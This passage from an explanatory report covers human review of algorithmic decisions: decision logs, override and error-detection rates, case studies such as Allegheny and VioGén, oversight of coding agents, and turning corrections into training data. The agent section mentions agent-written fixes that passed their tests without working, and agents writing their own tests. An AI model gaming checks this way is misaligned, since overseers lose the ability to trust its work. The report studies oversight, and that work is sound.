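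The law has also changed. The complaint invokes Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions. The ICO's *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment* distinguishes this article from Articles 22A to 22D, which replaced it under the Data (Use and Access) Act. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO's view that the change turns a prohibition with exceptions into "a right of challenge with safeguards". People who must challenge a decision themselves depend even more on a record of what the reviewer did.

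### Reason codes and free text

An office can ask reviewers to give their reasons as fixed codes or as free text. Fixed codes are quick to enter and easy to count. If 30 entries have the code for out-of-date input, an analyst can find them in a minute and look for a common source. Free text takes longer to write and much longer to analyse, and different reviewers will describe the same fault in different words.

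But a list of codes covers only the faults that its writers expected. A reviewer who meets a new kind of error has to choose "other" or the nearest match, and one in a hurry may pick the first code on the list. Free text lets the reviewer describe the new error. In the example above, the code shows that some input was out of date, but only the sentence beside it identifies the housing register.

The best arrangement is probably a short list of codes with room for a sentence. For a rejected flag, the benefits office might use these:

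- The input data were wrong or out of date.
- The data were right, but the application has no problem.
- The problem is real, but the rules allow an exception.
- Other, with a compulsory explanation.

The code for exceptions matters because the model was right in those cases. If the analyst reported them to the vendor as wrong flags, or the vendor reused them as training labels, the model could learn to ignore real problems. The analyst should read the "other" entries every month and add a code when the same explanation keeps coming up. Existing codes should keep their meaning so that figures from different months stay comparable. But no format will help if reviewers avoid recording disagreement for fear of liability.

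A code for wrong input data is useful only if the error reaches whoever keeps the source record. Clearing the flag in the example does not correct the housing register, so the applicant's next claim could trigger another flag. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) describes this failure in a system that holds border records, not AI predictions. In October 2024 the Home Office introduced Helios, replacing a system in which a dedicated team corrected records in real time. Helios users could not amend records and had to report errors to the owner of the original data, but they had no dedicated way to do so. The Home Office also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record that needed correcting.

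In the first ten days staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. The Home Office acknowledged that staff may not have reported other errors because they did not know how. It introduced a temporary reporting system in October 2025, more than a year after Helios launched. By March 2026 staff had raised more than 6,500 incidents through it, and about 5,000 incorrect records were gone.

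### Logging duties under the AI Act

The AI Act's rules on automatic logs leave out much of what a decision log needs. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be capable of logging throughout its lifetime, which Punzi and colleagues describe as a duty to set up and maintain ongoing record-keeping. The logs must cover events that are relevant to three purposes:

- identifying risks and substantial modifications
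- monitoring by the deployer
- the provider's post-market monitoring, which the text marked up by Osborne Clarke defines as collecting and reviewing experience from use to identify any need for corrective or preventive action.

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

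None of these three provisions requires anyone to record a reviewer's reasons. Article 12 comes closest. For remote biometric identification, it requires the log to identify the people who verified a match, but not to include their reasons. An override of a benefits model is arguably an event relevant to monitoring, but Article 12 does not mention overrides.

Automatic logging may also miss the review. If the model sends its flags to a separate casework program and the reviewer clears them there, the model's log will contain the flag but not the reviewer's decision. The office would have to link the two records by case number. The contract should also state who controls the model's log, because the office's duty to keep logs does not extend to files that only the vendor controls.

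Six months is a short time to keep records of a benefits decision. If the office kept entries for only that long, it could delete the one from 12 March in mid-September, and it could not use the log to answer an applicant who asked about her claim a year later. The law's reference to the system's purpose suggests that the office should keep entries for at least as long as applicants can appeal. The office will also need recorded reasons in order to give applicants the meaningful explanation the AI Act entitles them to.

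### Applicants' privacy and the monitoring of staff

A detailed log is also a new collection of sensitive information. A benefits file may contain medical letters, bank statements and details of other people in the household, and reviewers may repeat any of these in free text. EU data protection law continues to apply to personal data that organisations process under the AI Act, according to the text from Osborne Clarke.

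The office can limit the risk by storing pointers to documents instead of copies and by telling reviewers to write "medical letter of 3 March" without naming the illness. Pointers work only while the documents exist, so the office has to delete the log entry and the documents on the same schedule. Privacy International alleges that the Home Office may keep some IPIC data for at least five years after deleting all other relevant personal data, and that the tool for reviewing ankle tags appears to have no time limit. Keeping everything indefinitely might help an investigator, but it also leaves sensitive data available for purposes that nobody mentioned to the people concerned. Helios illustrates the opposite mistake, because a log without case numbers protects applicants' privacy but makes their records impossible to correct.

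Reviewers have reasons to worry too. Managers could easily use a log of their identity, their decisions and the minutes they spent on each case to rank them. The log would make the review worse if managers used it to enforce the productivity targets that encourage quick acceptance, or if they treated frequent overrides as a sign of poor work, because reviewers would then agree with the model more often.

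The log should distinguish between reviewers, because the office needs to notice if one person upholds almost every flag or has misunderstood a rule. A code such as R07 lets the analyst see such a pattern without knowing who the reviewer is. The service manager could keep the list of names separately and open it only for stated purposes, such as an appeal, training or suspected misconduct. The office could also record how many cases were waiting that day, so that a reviewer who spent two minutes on a file could show that 80 others were in the queue.

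## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

The benefits office can use its decision log to count how many flags its reviewers rejected last month. To find out whether they rejected the right ones, someone has to determine the correct answer for at least some of the cases, including cases where the reviewer agreed with the model.

### Three measures

The *override rate* is the share of reviewed predictions that reviewers reject. The *error detection rate* is the same share calculated only for reviewed predictions that were wrong. A third measure is the share of overrides in which the reviewer was right to disagree with the model.

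Suppose reviewers reject 300 of the month's 1,000 flags. Of the rejected flags, 240 were wrong. The other 60 were right, so those applications now go ahead with a real problem.

| Reviewer's decision | Wrong flags | Right flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Upheld | 160 | 540 | 700 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The override rate is 300 out of 1,000, or 30 per cent. The error detection rate is 240 out of 400, or 60 per cent. The share of overrides that were right is 240 out of 300, or 80 per cent.

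Before the review there were 400 wrong flags and 200 missed problems, or 600 errors in total. Reviewers corrected 240 of the wrong flags but found none of the missed problems, and they added 60 missed problems of their own. That left 160 wrong flags and 260 missed problems, a total of 420 errors, which is 30 per cent fewer than before. An office that cares mainly about people losing money they are entitled to would be pleased with this result, but one that cares mainly about fraud might not be.

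For comparison, a reviewer who rejected 300 flags at random would reject about 120 wrong ones and 180 right ones. The override rate would still be 30 per cent, but the error detection rate would also be 30 per cent, and total errors would rise from 600 to 660. Reviewers are telling wrong flags from right ones only if their error detection rate is higher than their override rate. They reduce total errors only if more than half of their overrides are correct.

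The override rate alone is therefore close to useless as a measure of quality. A rate of 3 per cent, or 30 rejected flags, would reflect perfect work if the model had raised only 30 wrong flags and reviewers had found them all. But the office's model raises 400 wrong flags, so 30 rejections could catch at most 7.5 per cent of them, which suggests that hardly anyone is reading the files.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that European and British data protection guidance treats very frequent agreement between reviewers and a model as a sign that decisions are effectively automated. Frequent agreement is a sensible reason to investigate, but setting a target override rate would be harmful because reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct flags.

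### Checking a sample of the reviewed flags

The office cannot get the numbers 240 and 60 from its log, which records only 300 rejections and 700 acceptances. It could ask the benefits specialist to re-examine 100 rejected and 100 accepted flags, chosen at random, without seeing the first reviewer's decisions.

If the specialist finds that 80 of the 100 rejected flags were wrong, the office can estimate that reviewers caught 240 wrong flags. If 23 of the 100 upheld flags were also wrong, reviewers missed about 161. The estimated error detection rate is then 240 out of 401, or 60 per cent. With samples this small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 50 and 70 per cent.

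An office is more likely to skip the sample of upheld flags than any other, because most of those flags drew no complaint. Without that sample, the office can't estimate how many wrong flags its reviewers let through. The specialist can also be wrong, and will tend to miss the same errors as colleagues who had the same training and look at the same file.

### The 9,000 applications that nobody reviews

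All three measures cover only the flagged applications. If the 200 problems the model missed are included, reviewers corrected 240 of its 600 wrong predictions, or 40 per cent. An office that reports an error detection rate of 60 per cent should say that the rate covers only flagged applications.

The analyst's random check of unflagged applications would let the office estimate how many problems were missed. If 450 files contain ten missed problems, or 2.2 per cent, scaling up to all 9,000 gives the correct figure of 200, but the office could not be at all sure of it. The standard error is the square root of 0.022 × 0.978 ÷ 450, or about 0.7 percentage points. A range of roughly two standard errors either side runs from 0.9 to 3.6 per cent, or about 80 to 320 missed problems.

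This margin is wide for so much work, but it would still rule out some assumptions, such as that the model misses hardly anything. Quadrupling the sample to 1,800 would halve the margin, narrowing the range to between 140 and 260. The office could check 450 applications a month for four months and pool the results, provided that the vendor doesn't change the model during that time.

Checking only the applications that scored just below the 0.60 threshold would probably find more problems with the same number of checks, because a score of 0.58 is more suspicious than one of 0.05. But the office could not extrapolate the result to all 9,000 applications, and it would never discover a type of problem to which the model gives very low scores. A sensible compromise is to check a larger share of the applications near the threshold, keep some checks for the rest, and weight the two groups by their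 size when estimating the total.

### Planted cases and review times

Another way to measure error detection is to put cases with known answers into the queue. The office could take closed applications in which an appeal or later evidence showed the correct decision, change the names and dates, and mix them in with live work. The set must contain correct flags as well as wrong ones, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects every flag would get a perfect score. Someone also has to remove the planted cases before they trigger a payment or a letter.

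If reviewers reject 24 of 40 planted wrong flags, the estimated detection rate is 60 per cent, give or take about 15 points. That is precise enough to spot a serious problem in the team, but a reviewer who sees only five of the 40 might do well or badly by luck. Staff should know that the office plants cases, though not which ones. They may then read everything more carefully, in which case a month-long test would overstate how many errors they catch after it ends.

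Review times are easier to collect because they are already in the decision log. In the best-known example of very short reviews, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in March 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims for tests that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed off the refusals in batches. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings.

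The reply is about the system's purpose, but nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, whatever the purpose. Still, the figure doesn't measure how many of the refusals were wrong. The doctors' average time would be the same whether the list of mismatched codes was nearly always right or full of mistakes. The benefits office would have the same difficulty with a reviewer who clears a flag in 40 seconds. It would have to compare review times with the results of planted cases or second checks before it could decide what review time is too short.

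### Child-welfare screeners with faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced something close to a large test with planted errors. Screeners on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate calls about possible abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a model has scored each call from 1 to 20, based on the estimated risk that a child will later be placed in care or be the subject of another call. If the score for placement in care reaches 18, the screen displays "mandatory screen-in", and screeners need a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

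The county later found that the live system had been calculating some inputs wrongly, often as zero, so screeners had seen incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study how people respond to wrong scores. They recalculated the scores and compared them with what screeners saw and did up to December 2017. Their data, which also cover the 19 months before the launch, include 11,802 referrals.

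The screeners paid attention to the model. They investigated about 45 per cent of referrals both before and after its introduction, but chose different ones. Among referrals that qualified for the mandatory label under the recalculated scores, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

Screeners sometimes overrode the mandatory label, and did so somewhat more often when it was shown by mistake. They investigated 66 per cent of all referrals that carried the label on screen, but only 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. In the terms used for the benefits office, the override rate was 34 per cent and the error detection rate was 43 per cent. Each override required a supervisor's approval.

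Screeners were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the others. After visiting the families, investigators opened a case for more than half of the first group and only 15 per cent of the second, so the screeners' suspicions seem to have been well founded.

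There are two reasons for caution about the 43 per cent. First, a label counts as "wrong" if it differs from what the model should have displayed. A referral with a true score of 17 shouldn't get the mandatory label, but a screener may still have good reasons to investigate it. Second, investigators visited families only after a decision to investigate, so nobody knows what they would have found in the families whose referrals screeners rejected.

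De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest that the screeners did reasonably well because they had heard the call, could look up the family's correct history in the county's records, and had learned the job before the county began using the model. The last reason is worrying for the benefits office, where reviewers who join after the introduction of model 1.0 may never have judged an application without a flag on it and may not know what to look for when the flag is wrong.

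### Police and prison staff in Spain

The Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more violence. An officer asks a series of questions, the software calculates a risk level from the answers, and the officer can change that level. According to officials quoted in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), the police accept the software's risk level about 95 per cent of the time.

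That 95 per cent figure may date from 2014. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) and *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, both give the same percentage and attribute it to a study from that year. The officials may have been repeating the old figure, or they may have had a newer count that gave the same result. The Eticas audit also describes the figure in two ways. It first reports that 95 per cent of risk scores stayed unaltered, and then that 95 per cent of officers chose not to alter the score. These are different claims, because 95 per cent of scores would stay unaltered even if every officer changed one score in 20.

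In either version, the override rate is about 5 per cent, which has the same weakness as the 3 per cent in the benefits office. The officers cannot be judged without knowing how many of the scores were wrong. Interior Ministry figures in the same New York Times article give some idea. About 8 per cent of women whose risk was rated "negligible" and 14 per cent of those whose risk was rated "low" reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the victims had one of these two ratings.

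These outcomes are terrible, but they can't be converted into an error detection rate, because an officer may have had no information that pointed to a higher risk. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, urges caution about criticising VioGén for failing to predict killings, because they are so rare that any attempt to predict them produces a great many false alarms. Many women with a high rating suffer no further attack, probably in part because the police protected them, and this can make a correct rating look wrong.

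More overrides would not necessarily have helped, either. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which VioGén rated a woman's risk as low, and the officers used their own judgement to reduce it to "not appreciated" without making further enquiries, which made the assessment worse. In 2020 Spain's National Court found against the Interior Ministry for the inadequate protection she had received.

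All these figures describe earlier versions of the system. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul in January 2025. That month, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025) signed an instruction establishing a new protocol for assessing risk, so the old acceptance rate may not describe what officers do now.

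Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to rate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. It uses 43 risk factors and affected about 7,713 people as of 2022, according to Euronews (2024). Staff may disagree with the rating, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that staff evaluations seem to match it in the great majority of cases, though it gives no percentage. Eticas also concludes that people mostly seem to accept the result by default.

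Staff would have had many errors to correct. Eticas cites a study of 410 prisoners who received temporary release in 2010, in which 42.7 per cent of those rated at medium or high risk of violence did not reoffend. Martínez Garay also finds that RisCanvi identifies low-risk people fairly well but high-risk people much less well. Her team thinks low ratings should be used to relax a prisoner's conditions, but high ratings should not automatically tighten them. This rule would protect prisoners from the tool's most common error even if staff never noticed it.

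Catalan government sources told the newspaper Ara that RisCanvi's "level of success" is between 75 and 80 per cent, and conceded that it sometimes gives false negatives. This single success rate is as hard to interpret as the 94 per cent figure for the benefits office's model.

*A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) reports an experiment with a version of RisCanvi in which crowdworkers and people with relevant training predicted reoffending under identical conditions. The trained group was more accurate, so experiments that recruit only crowdworkers may underestimate professionals' accuracy. In focus groups, professionals rejected full automation but thought the tool could help with training and with double-checking difficult cases.

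### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Green thinks the evidence as a whole is much bleaker than the Allegheny result. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, others require that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all of them rely on oversight that research suggests people cannot provide.

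Automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify the output. When people override a prediction, they often do so in the wrong cases. American judges frequently overrule a recommendation to release a defendant, and in several places they have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. Explaining predictions doesn't reliably help, since explanations can make people trust a wrong prediction more.

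The second half of Green's argument is about what happens when lawmakers believe in a safeguard that doesn't work. His main example is a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on a commercial risk score. The court doubted the score's accuracy and fairness but allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It was also reassured that the defendant would have received the same sentence without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it changes no decisions, and needs to be good enough to justify any changes it does make. In his view, the promise of human review allowed the court to approve a tool it did not trust. That promise also shifts the blame for errors from the people who bought the system to the people who operate it, much as Elish describes.

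He would keep the reviewers but require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the system.

The evidence is arguably less uniform than this suggests. Green himself cites the Allegheny study as an exception, and it is particularly relevant because it involved trained staff making real decisions. The type of task matters too. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks, which have an answer that a person could in principle find out, from prognostic ones, which concern the future. Much of Green's evidence is about predicting crime, and a judge can't look up what a defendant is going to do. A benefits reviewer can check whether an applicant has moved house by looking at the tenancy agreement. Errors should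 therefore be easier to catch in diagnostic work, although people, including pilots and doctors, show automation bias there too.

Gaube and colleagues ask less of the individual reviewer. They treat human oversight as one layer of a larger system for managing risk, and they distinguish three increasingly ambitious goals for it. People can take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or work with it to perform better than either would alone. An office might achieve the first without coming close to the third. Their reading of the evidence is still similar to Green's. Writing in 2026, they cite research from as recently as 2025 in which overseers failed to notice inaccurate outputs or to intervene effectively, and they warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control.

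Better design might raise detection rates. Green mentions experiments in which people made better use of a prediction if they had to record a preliminary decision before seeing it. The benefits office could try this by showing reviewers the application before the flag, though each case would take some extra time. But Green doubts that design can solve the whole problem, partly because if a system is unjust in itself, for example because it extends surveillance, a reviewer who removes its errors only makes it harder to oppose.

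His argument seems strongest as a case for testing reviewers before the system is in use. Most offices would find out whether their reviewers catch errors, if at all, only after the system had been running for a while. The benefits office could run a trial with a few hundred old applications before it starts using model 1.0. If the trial suggested a 60 per cent detection rate, managers would know that they were choosing a process with about 420 errors a month. They could decide whether that was acceptable, and the reviewers would not have to answer for the managers' choice.

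### Reviewing software agents

A benefits reviewer judges one prediction at a time, whereas a *software agent* plans a task and carries it out in a series of actions, such as reading files, changing code and running programs. The chance of at least one mistake grows with each action. If each of an agent's 50 actions has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, about 40 per cent of its runs will contain at least one mistake.

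For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise AI agents. The developers did much of this work before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, blocked certain actions such as deletions, worked out a plan with the agent and split large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched the agent work, perhaps partly because the small tasks finished quickly. Those who noticed an agent going wrong often found it easier to stop it and start again than to correct it.

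Most of the checking happened at the end, and it was hard. The developers had not written the code, so they understood it less well than their own, and there was a lot of it. Whenever they asked the agent to fix something, it might change other parts too, so they had to review everything again. Some were extremely thorough. "I read every single line. I approve every single line," one of them said. Others relied on four shortcuts:

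- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the changes or the agent's own summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

The last of these is the most troubling, because people check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the code "looked legit". Tests are a better substitute for reading the code, but only if they cover what matters, and an agent can write the tests as well as the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite other research that found agent-written fixes that passed their tests but did not work.

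They regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read, and they may be right. But all the participants were experienced users of agents, and 12 of the 17 worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. Less experienced users might take the same shortcuts but be worse at judging when they are safe.

The interviews also provide no error detection rate, and it is not obvious how to calculate one. If a developer accepts a change that took the agent 50 actions, the log might contain a single acceptance, even though nobody looked at 49 of the actions. An override rate based on such entries would be a poor measure of how often reviewers catch errors. Planted errors could work better. A team could insert known bugs into some agent-written changes before review, remove them before release, and compare detection rates between developers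 who read the code and those who read only the test results.

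## Using corrections as training data and documenting the dataset

Rejecting a flag settles one application, but it affects how the model treats later ones only if someone turns the decision into a training label. On 12 March, for example, a reviewer rejected the flag on application 2026-03-0417 because the housing register still had the applicant's old address.

First, the analyst selects log entries suitable for training. This entry qualifies because it identifies the model snapshot and the stored input, and because the register later confirmed the new address. An entry containing only "accepted" would not qualify. A second person then labels the application without seeing the flag or the reviewer's decision. If this person and the reviewer both find no problem, the application is labeled as having no problem. If they disagree, the benefits specialist decides. When the month's labels are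 complete, the analyst freezes them as a numbered dataset version. Later corrections go into the next version, so anyone can find out which labels a given model was trained on. The vendor retrains the model on the frozen version, and the office must then decide whether to accept the retrained model.

The analyst should not fix errors in the file before adding it to the dataset. If she replaced the old address with the new one, the example would no longer contain a mismatch, and the model would learn nothing from it about out-of-date registers. The dataset should contain the input that the model scored, errors included, because the next applicant's register entry may be wrong too.

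### Why an override is imperfect evidence

Skipping the second label and treating every reviewed decision as true would put reviewers' mistakes into the training data. In the month described above, reviewers upheld 160 wrong flags and rejected 60 right ones, so 220 of the 1,000 labels, or 22 per cent, would be wrong. The dataset would also leave out the 200 problems that the model missed.

Such labels would also make the existing model look better than it is. Reviewers upheld 700 flags, so 70 per cent of the flags would count as correct, when the true figure is 60 per cent. Because the data would contain no problems that the model missed, the model would appear to find every problem.

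Reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be random, because people lean towards an answer they are shown. For image labelling, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared labels from people who saw a proposed answer with a small set from people who did not, and used the difference to correct the rest statistically. The correction removed up to about half of the lean towards the proposed answer.

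Requiring extra work for each correction makes this worse. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked AI annotations of emissions tables. Those who had to supply the right answer whenever they reported an error made fewer corrections and let more errors through, though they also made fewer unnecessary changes. A benefits office that asks for an explanation only when a reviewer rejects a flag should expect something similar, and the flags that reviewers wrongly accepted would enter its training data as confirmed problems.

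Policy exceptions also produce wrong labels, but the reason codes make these easy to fix. If 20 of the 60 correct flags that reviewers rejected have the exception code, the analyst can change those 20 labels to "real problem" directly from the log.

### Cases without a label

The absence of the 200 missed problems is an example of *selective labels*, which arise when past decisions determine whose outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates this with bail. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody can find out whether that person would have committed a crime after release. In the benefits office, the model does most of the selecting because reviewers see only the cases it flags.

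Retraining on the selected cases can make a model worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy example in which all the cases the model accepts have the same label, and retraining on those cases alone pushes the model to its most extreme setting. The office's data are more balanced because they include both correct and incorrect flags, but a model retrained on them would still learn nothing about kinds of application it has never flagged.

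The office could fill the gap by labelling all 9,000 unflagged applications "no problem". It would then have 10,000 labels, 420 of them wrong. The error rate would fall from 22 per cent to 4.2 per cent, but 260 of the 800 real problems would be labelled "no problem": the 200 that the model missed and the 60 that reviewers let through. A new model that learned these labels perfectly would miss 260 problems a month, compared with 200 for model 1.0.

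Those 9,000 extra labels are the model's own predictions. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that retraining a model on a mixture of human labels and an earlier model's output could raise accuracy while increasing bias. Better accuracy after retraining would therefore be poor evidence that the office had dealt with the missed problems.

*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) describes a harsher version of this choice in medicine, where models predict whether patients will recover brain function after a cardiac arrest. When doctors withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. A common solution is to assume that the doctors were right, but a model trained on that assumption can copy their mistakes and produce self-fulfilling prophecies. The office likewise assumes that a refusal was right if it labels the application "real problem" because the applicant did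 not appeal.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates models separately on patients whose outcome is certain and on those for whom experts can only estimate what would have happened. The office could likewise mark which labels later evidence has confirmed and which depend on a reviewer's judgement alone.

### Blind relabelling and random sampling

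Suppose a second person relabels all 1,000 flagged applications without seeing the model's prediction or the first decision, and is right 90 per cent of the time. This person would disagree with 198 of the 220 wrong labels and, by mistake, with 78 of the 780 right ones. If the benefits specialist then settled all 276 disagreements correctly, 22 wrong labels would remain.

That result depends on the two people making different mistakes. If the same form misled both people in half of the 220 cases, 121 wrong labels would survive. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking label quality, addresses cases in which labellers agree because they share a bias. It lets the system accept a label, ask for another inspection, get a replacement label, send the case to arbitration or leave it unresolved. Leaving out applications that nobody can resolve is better than guessing, but a dataset without its hardest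 cases will make the model look better than it is.

The specialist should receive the disagreements in random order and without the annotators' names. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewers who check one annotator's work at a time quickly form an opinion of that person. They may then overlook errors or judge good work too harshly, and other people tend to agree with the reviewer's decisions.

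Annotators can judge an example themselves before seeing a language model's answer, as they did for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker. Checking the disagreements showed that the earlier routine labels were usually correct but often covered only about half of the relevant examples. For instance, annotators had not recognised an Italian remark meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a clue that the speaker was vegetarian. These figures come from examples chosen because of disagreements, so the routine labels as a whole were probably more complete.

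The office needs to label a random sample of unflagged applications, because relabelling the flagged ones can't reveal the 200 problems the model missed. DWP's control group includes low-risk requests for the same reason. Mixing flagged and unflagged applications also keeps the labelling blind, since anyone who receives only flagged applications knows what the model predicted.

A sample of 450 unflagged applications would contain about ten missed problems. Since 450 is one twentieth of 9,000, each sampled application should count 20 times in training, so that the ten examples stand for all 200. Ten examples may be too few to teach a model much, but a year of sampling would produce about 120.

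| Dataset built from one month | Labels | Wrong labels | Missed problems labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed decisions taken as true | 1,000 | 220 | 0 |
| The same, with unflagged applications labelled "no problem" | 10,000 | 420 | 0 |
| Flagged applications relabelled blind | 1,000 | 22 | 0 |
| The same, with 450 random unflagged applications | 1,450 | 22, plus any errors in the 450 | About 10 |

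At 15 minutes per file, the second labels for the flagged applications would take 250 hours, and reviewing the disagreements would take another 69. An office that does not have that much staff time could relabel a random sample of 200 flagged files and reserve them, along with the unflagged sample, for testing the model. If the test labels contain the reviewers' mistakes, a new model that repeats those mistakes will score higher than it should.

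### The seven parts of a datasheet

A dataset with 220 wrong labels can look identical in a spreadsheet to one with 22, so the datasheet has to explain the difference. Gebru and colleagues divide their datasheet into seven parts that roughly follow a dataset's life cycle. The right-hand column contains draft entries for the office's 1,450 applications.

| Part | Main questions | The office's entry |
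|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who created the dataset, why, and who paid? | The analyst created it so that the vendor can retrain and test the flagging model. The office paid. |
| Composition | What does it contain? Is it a sample? What errors does it have? | All 1,000 flagged applications from March 2026 and a random 450 of the 9,000 others, each of which counts 20 times. A later check suggests that about 2 per cent of the labels on flagged applications are wrong. |
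| Collection | Where did the data come from, and did the people concerned know? | Casework system and decision log, with the input that model 1.0 scored. The claim form tells applicants about this use. |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What did anyone do to the raw data, and do the originals still exist? | A second person labelled each file without seeing the flag or the first decision. The benefits specialist settled disagreements, 276 of them over flagged files. Policy exceptions count as real problems. The office keeps every individual label. |
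| Uses | What is the dataset suitable for, and what should nobody use it for? | Retraining and testing this model. Not for ranking reviewers or for checking other benefits. |
| Distribution | Who receives it, and on what terms? | The vendor only, under a contract that forbids passing it on. |
| Maintenance | Who looks after it? How do people report errors? Do old versions remain? | The analyst, through a shared mailbox. Corrections go into the next monthly version, with a list of changes. The office keeps each version until the last appeal that could depend on it is closed. |

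The most important question in the labelling part is whether the raw data still exist. If the analyst had overwritten the reviewers' decisions with the final labels, nobody could work out how often reviewers were wrong or relabel the files after the rules changed.

The maintenance section of the datasheet should include a contact and an erratum, which is a list of known errors. It should also cover who will update the dataset, how often, and how users will hear about it, along with any limits on how long the owner may keep personal data and whether older versions will stay available. For a benefits office, limits on keeping personal data conflict with keeping older versions available. A frozen version lets an investigator see what the model learned from, but it also contains applicants' private details, which the office must eventually delete. The datasheet should give the deletion date and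 list what will remain, such as the version number, the counts and the datasheet itself.

Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data and to answer them as they go. They worded the questions to discourage yes or no answers. Their earlier draft had a separate section on legal and ethical matters, but product teams tended to avoid it, so they moved its questions into the other sections. A datasheet is the creators' own description of a dataset and is not intended as proof of what it contains. The format suits data that change only occasionally. The decision log grows every day, so the office should write a datasheet for each frozen version of the log instead of a single one for the log itself.

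### Documenting the people who label

Datasheets cover who collected the data and how they were paid, but they have no separate question about who labelled it. In *CrowdWorkSheets*, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) provide such questions for datasets labelled by online crowdworkers. The questions cover five stages: writing the task, choosing the annotators, choosing the platform and the pay, turning individual answers into final labels, and maintaining the dataset.

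They argue that annotators are not interchangeable, even on tasks that seem objective. In one study they cite, medical experts were more likely than other people to mark a text as stating a medical relationship when it did not, because they already knew the relationship was true. A benefits specialist could make the same mistake by seeing a problem that is common among such applicants but unsupported by the file.

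Several of the questions apply easily to an office. One is what exact instructions the annotators received. Another is how individual answers relate to the final labels, because a majority vote can hide disagreement that users of the data would want to know about. The question about pay becomes one about workload, since a label that took six minutes deserves less confidence than one that took 15. Díaz and colleagues also ask which definitions could change. If the income limit for a benefit rises in April, some of March's "real problem" labels no longer fit the rules, although nobody made a mistake.

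### How complete dataset documentation is

Published datasets often lack this information. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked 100 popular datasets from four public repositories against a list based largely on the datasheet questions. Very few had more than half of the information:

- 95 described tasks for which people had already used the data.
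- 39 described how the creators had sampled, cleaned or labelled the data.
- 30 gave a contact for the owner.
- 2 named uses to avoid.
- None had an erratum or explained what happens to older versions.

The study first appeared in 2023, so practice may have improved. It also covered only the datasets' download pages, and some of the missing details may be in research papers. But a user who finds an error in a dataset needs the contact and the erratum on the download page.

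Rondina and colleagues also found that creators usually provided information when the repository's form had a field for it, and rarely otherwise. Compulsory fields for labelling and error reports might therefore work better than general advice. But an organisation can fill in a form without disclosing anything, as DWP did when it marked the fields for data collection and cleaning as withheld.

Software could draft some of this documentation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, tested language models that use research papers to draft documentation for models and datasets, and found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because answering the questions is meant to make creators think about their choices. The office could reasonably let software fill in counts and dates, and have the person who decided how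 to treat policy exceptions explain that decision.

### Laws on training-data summaries

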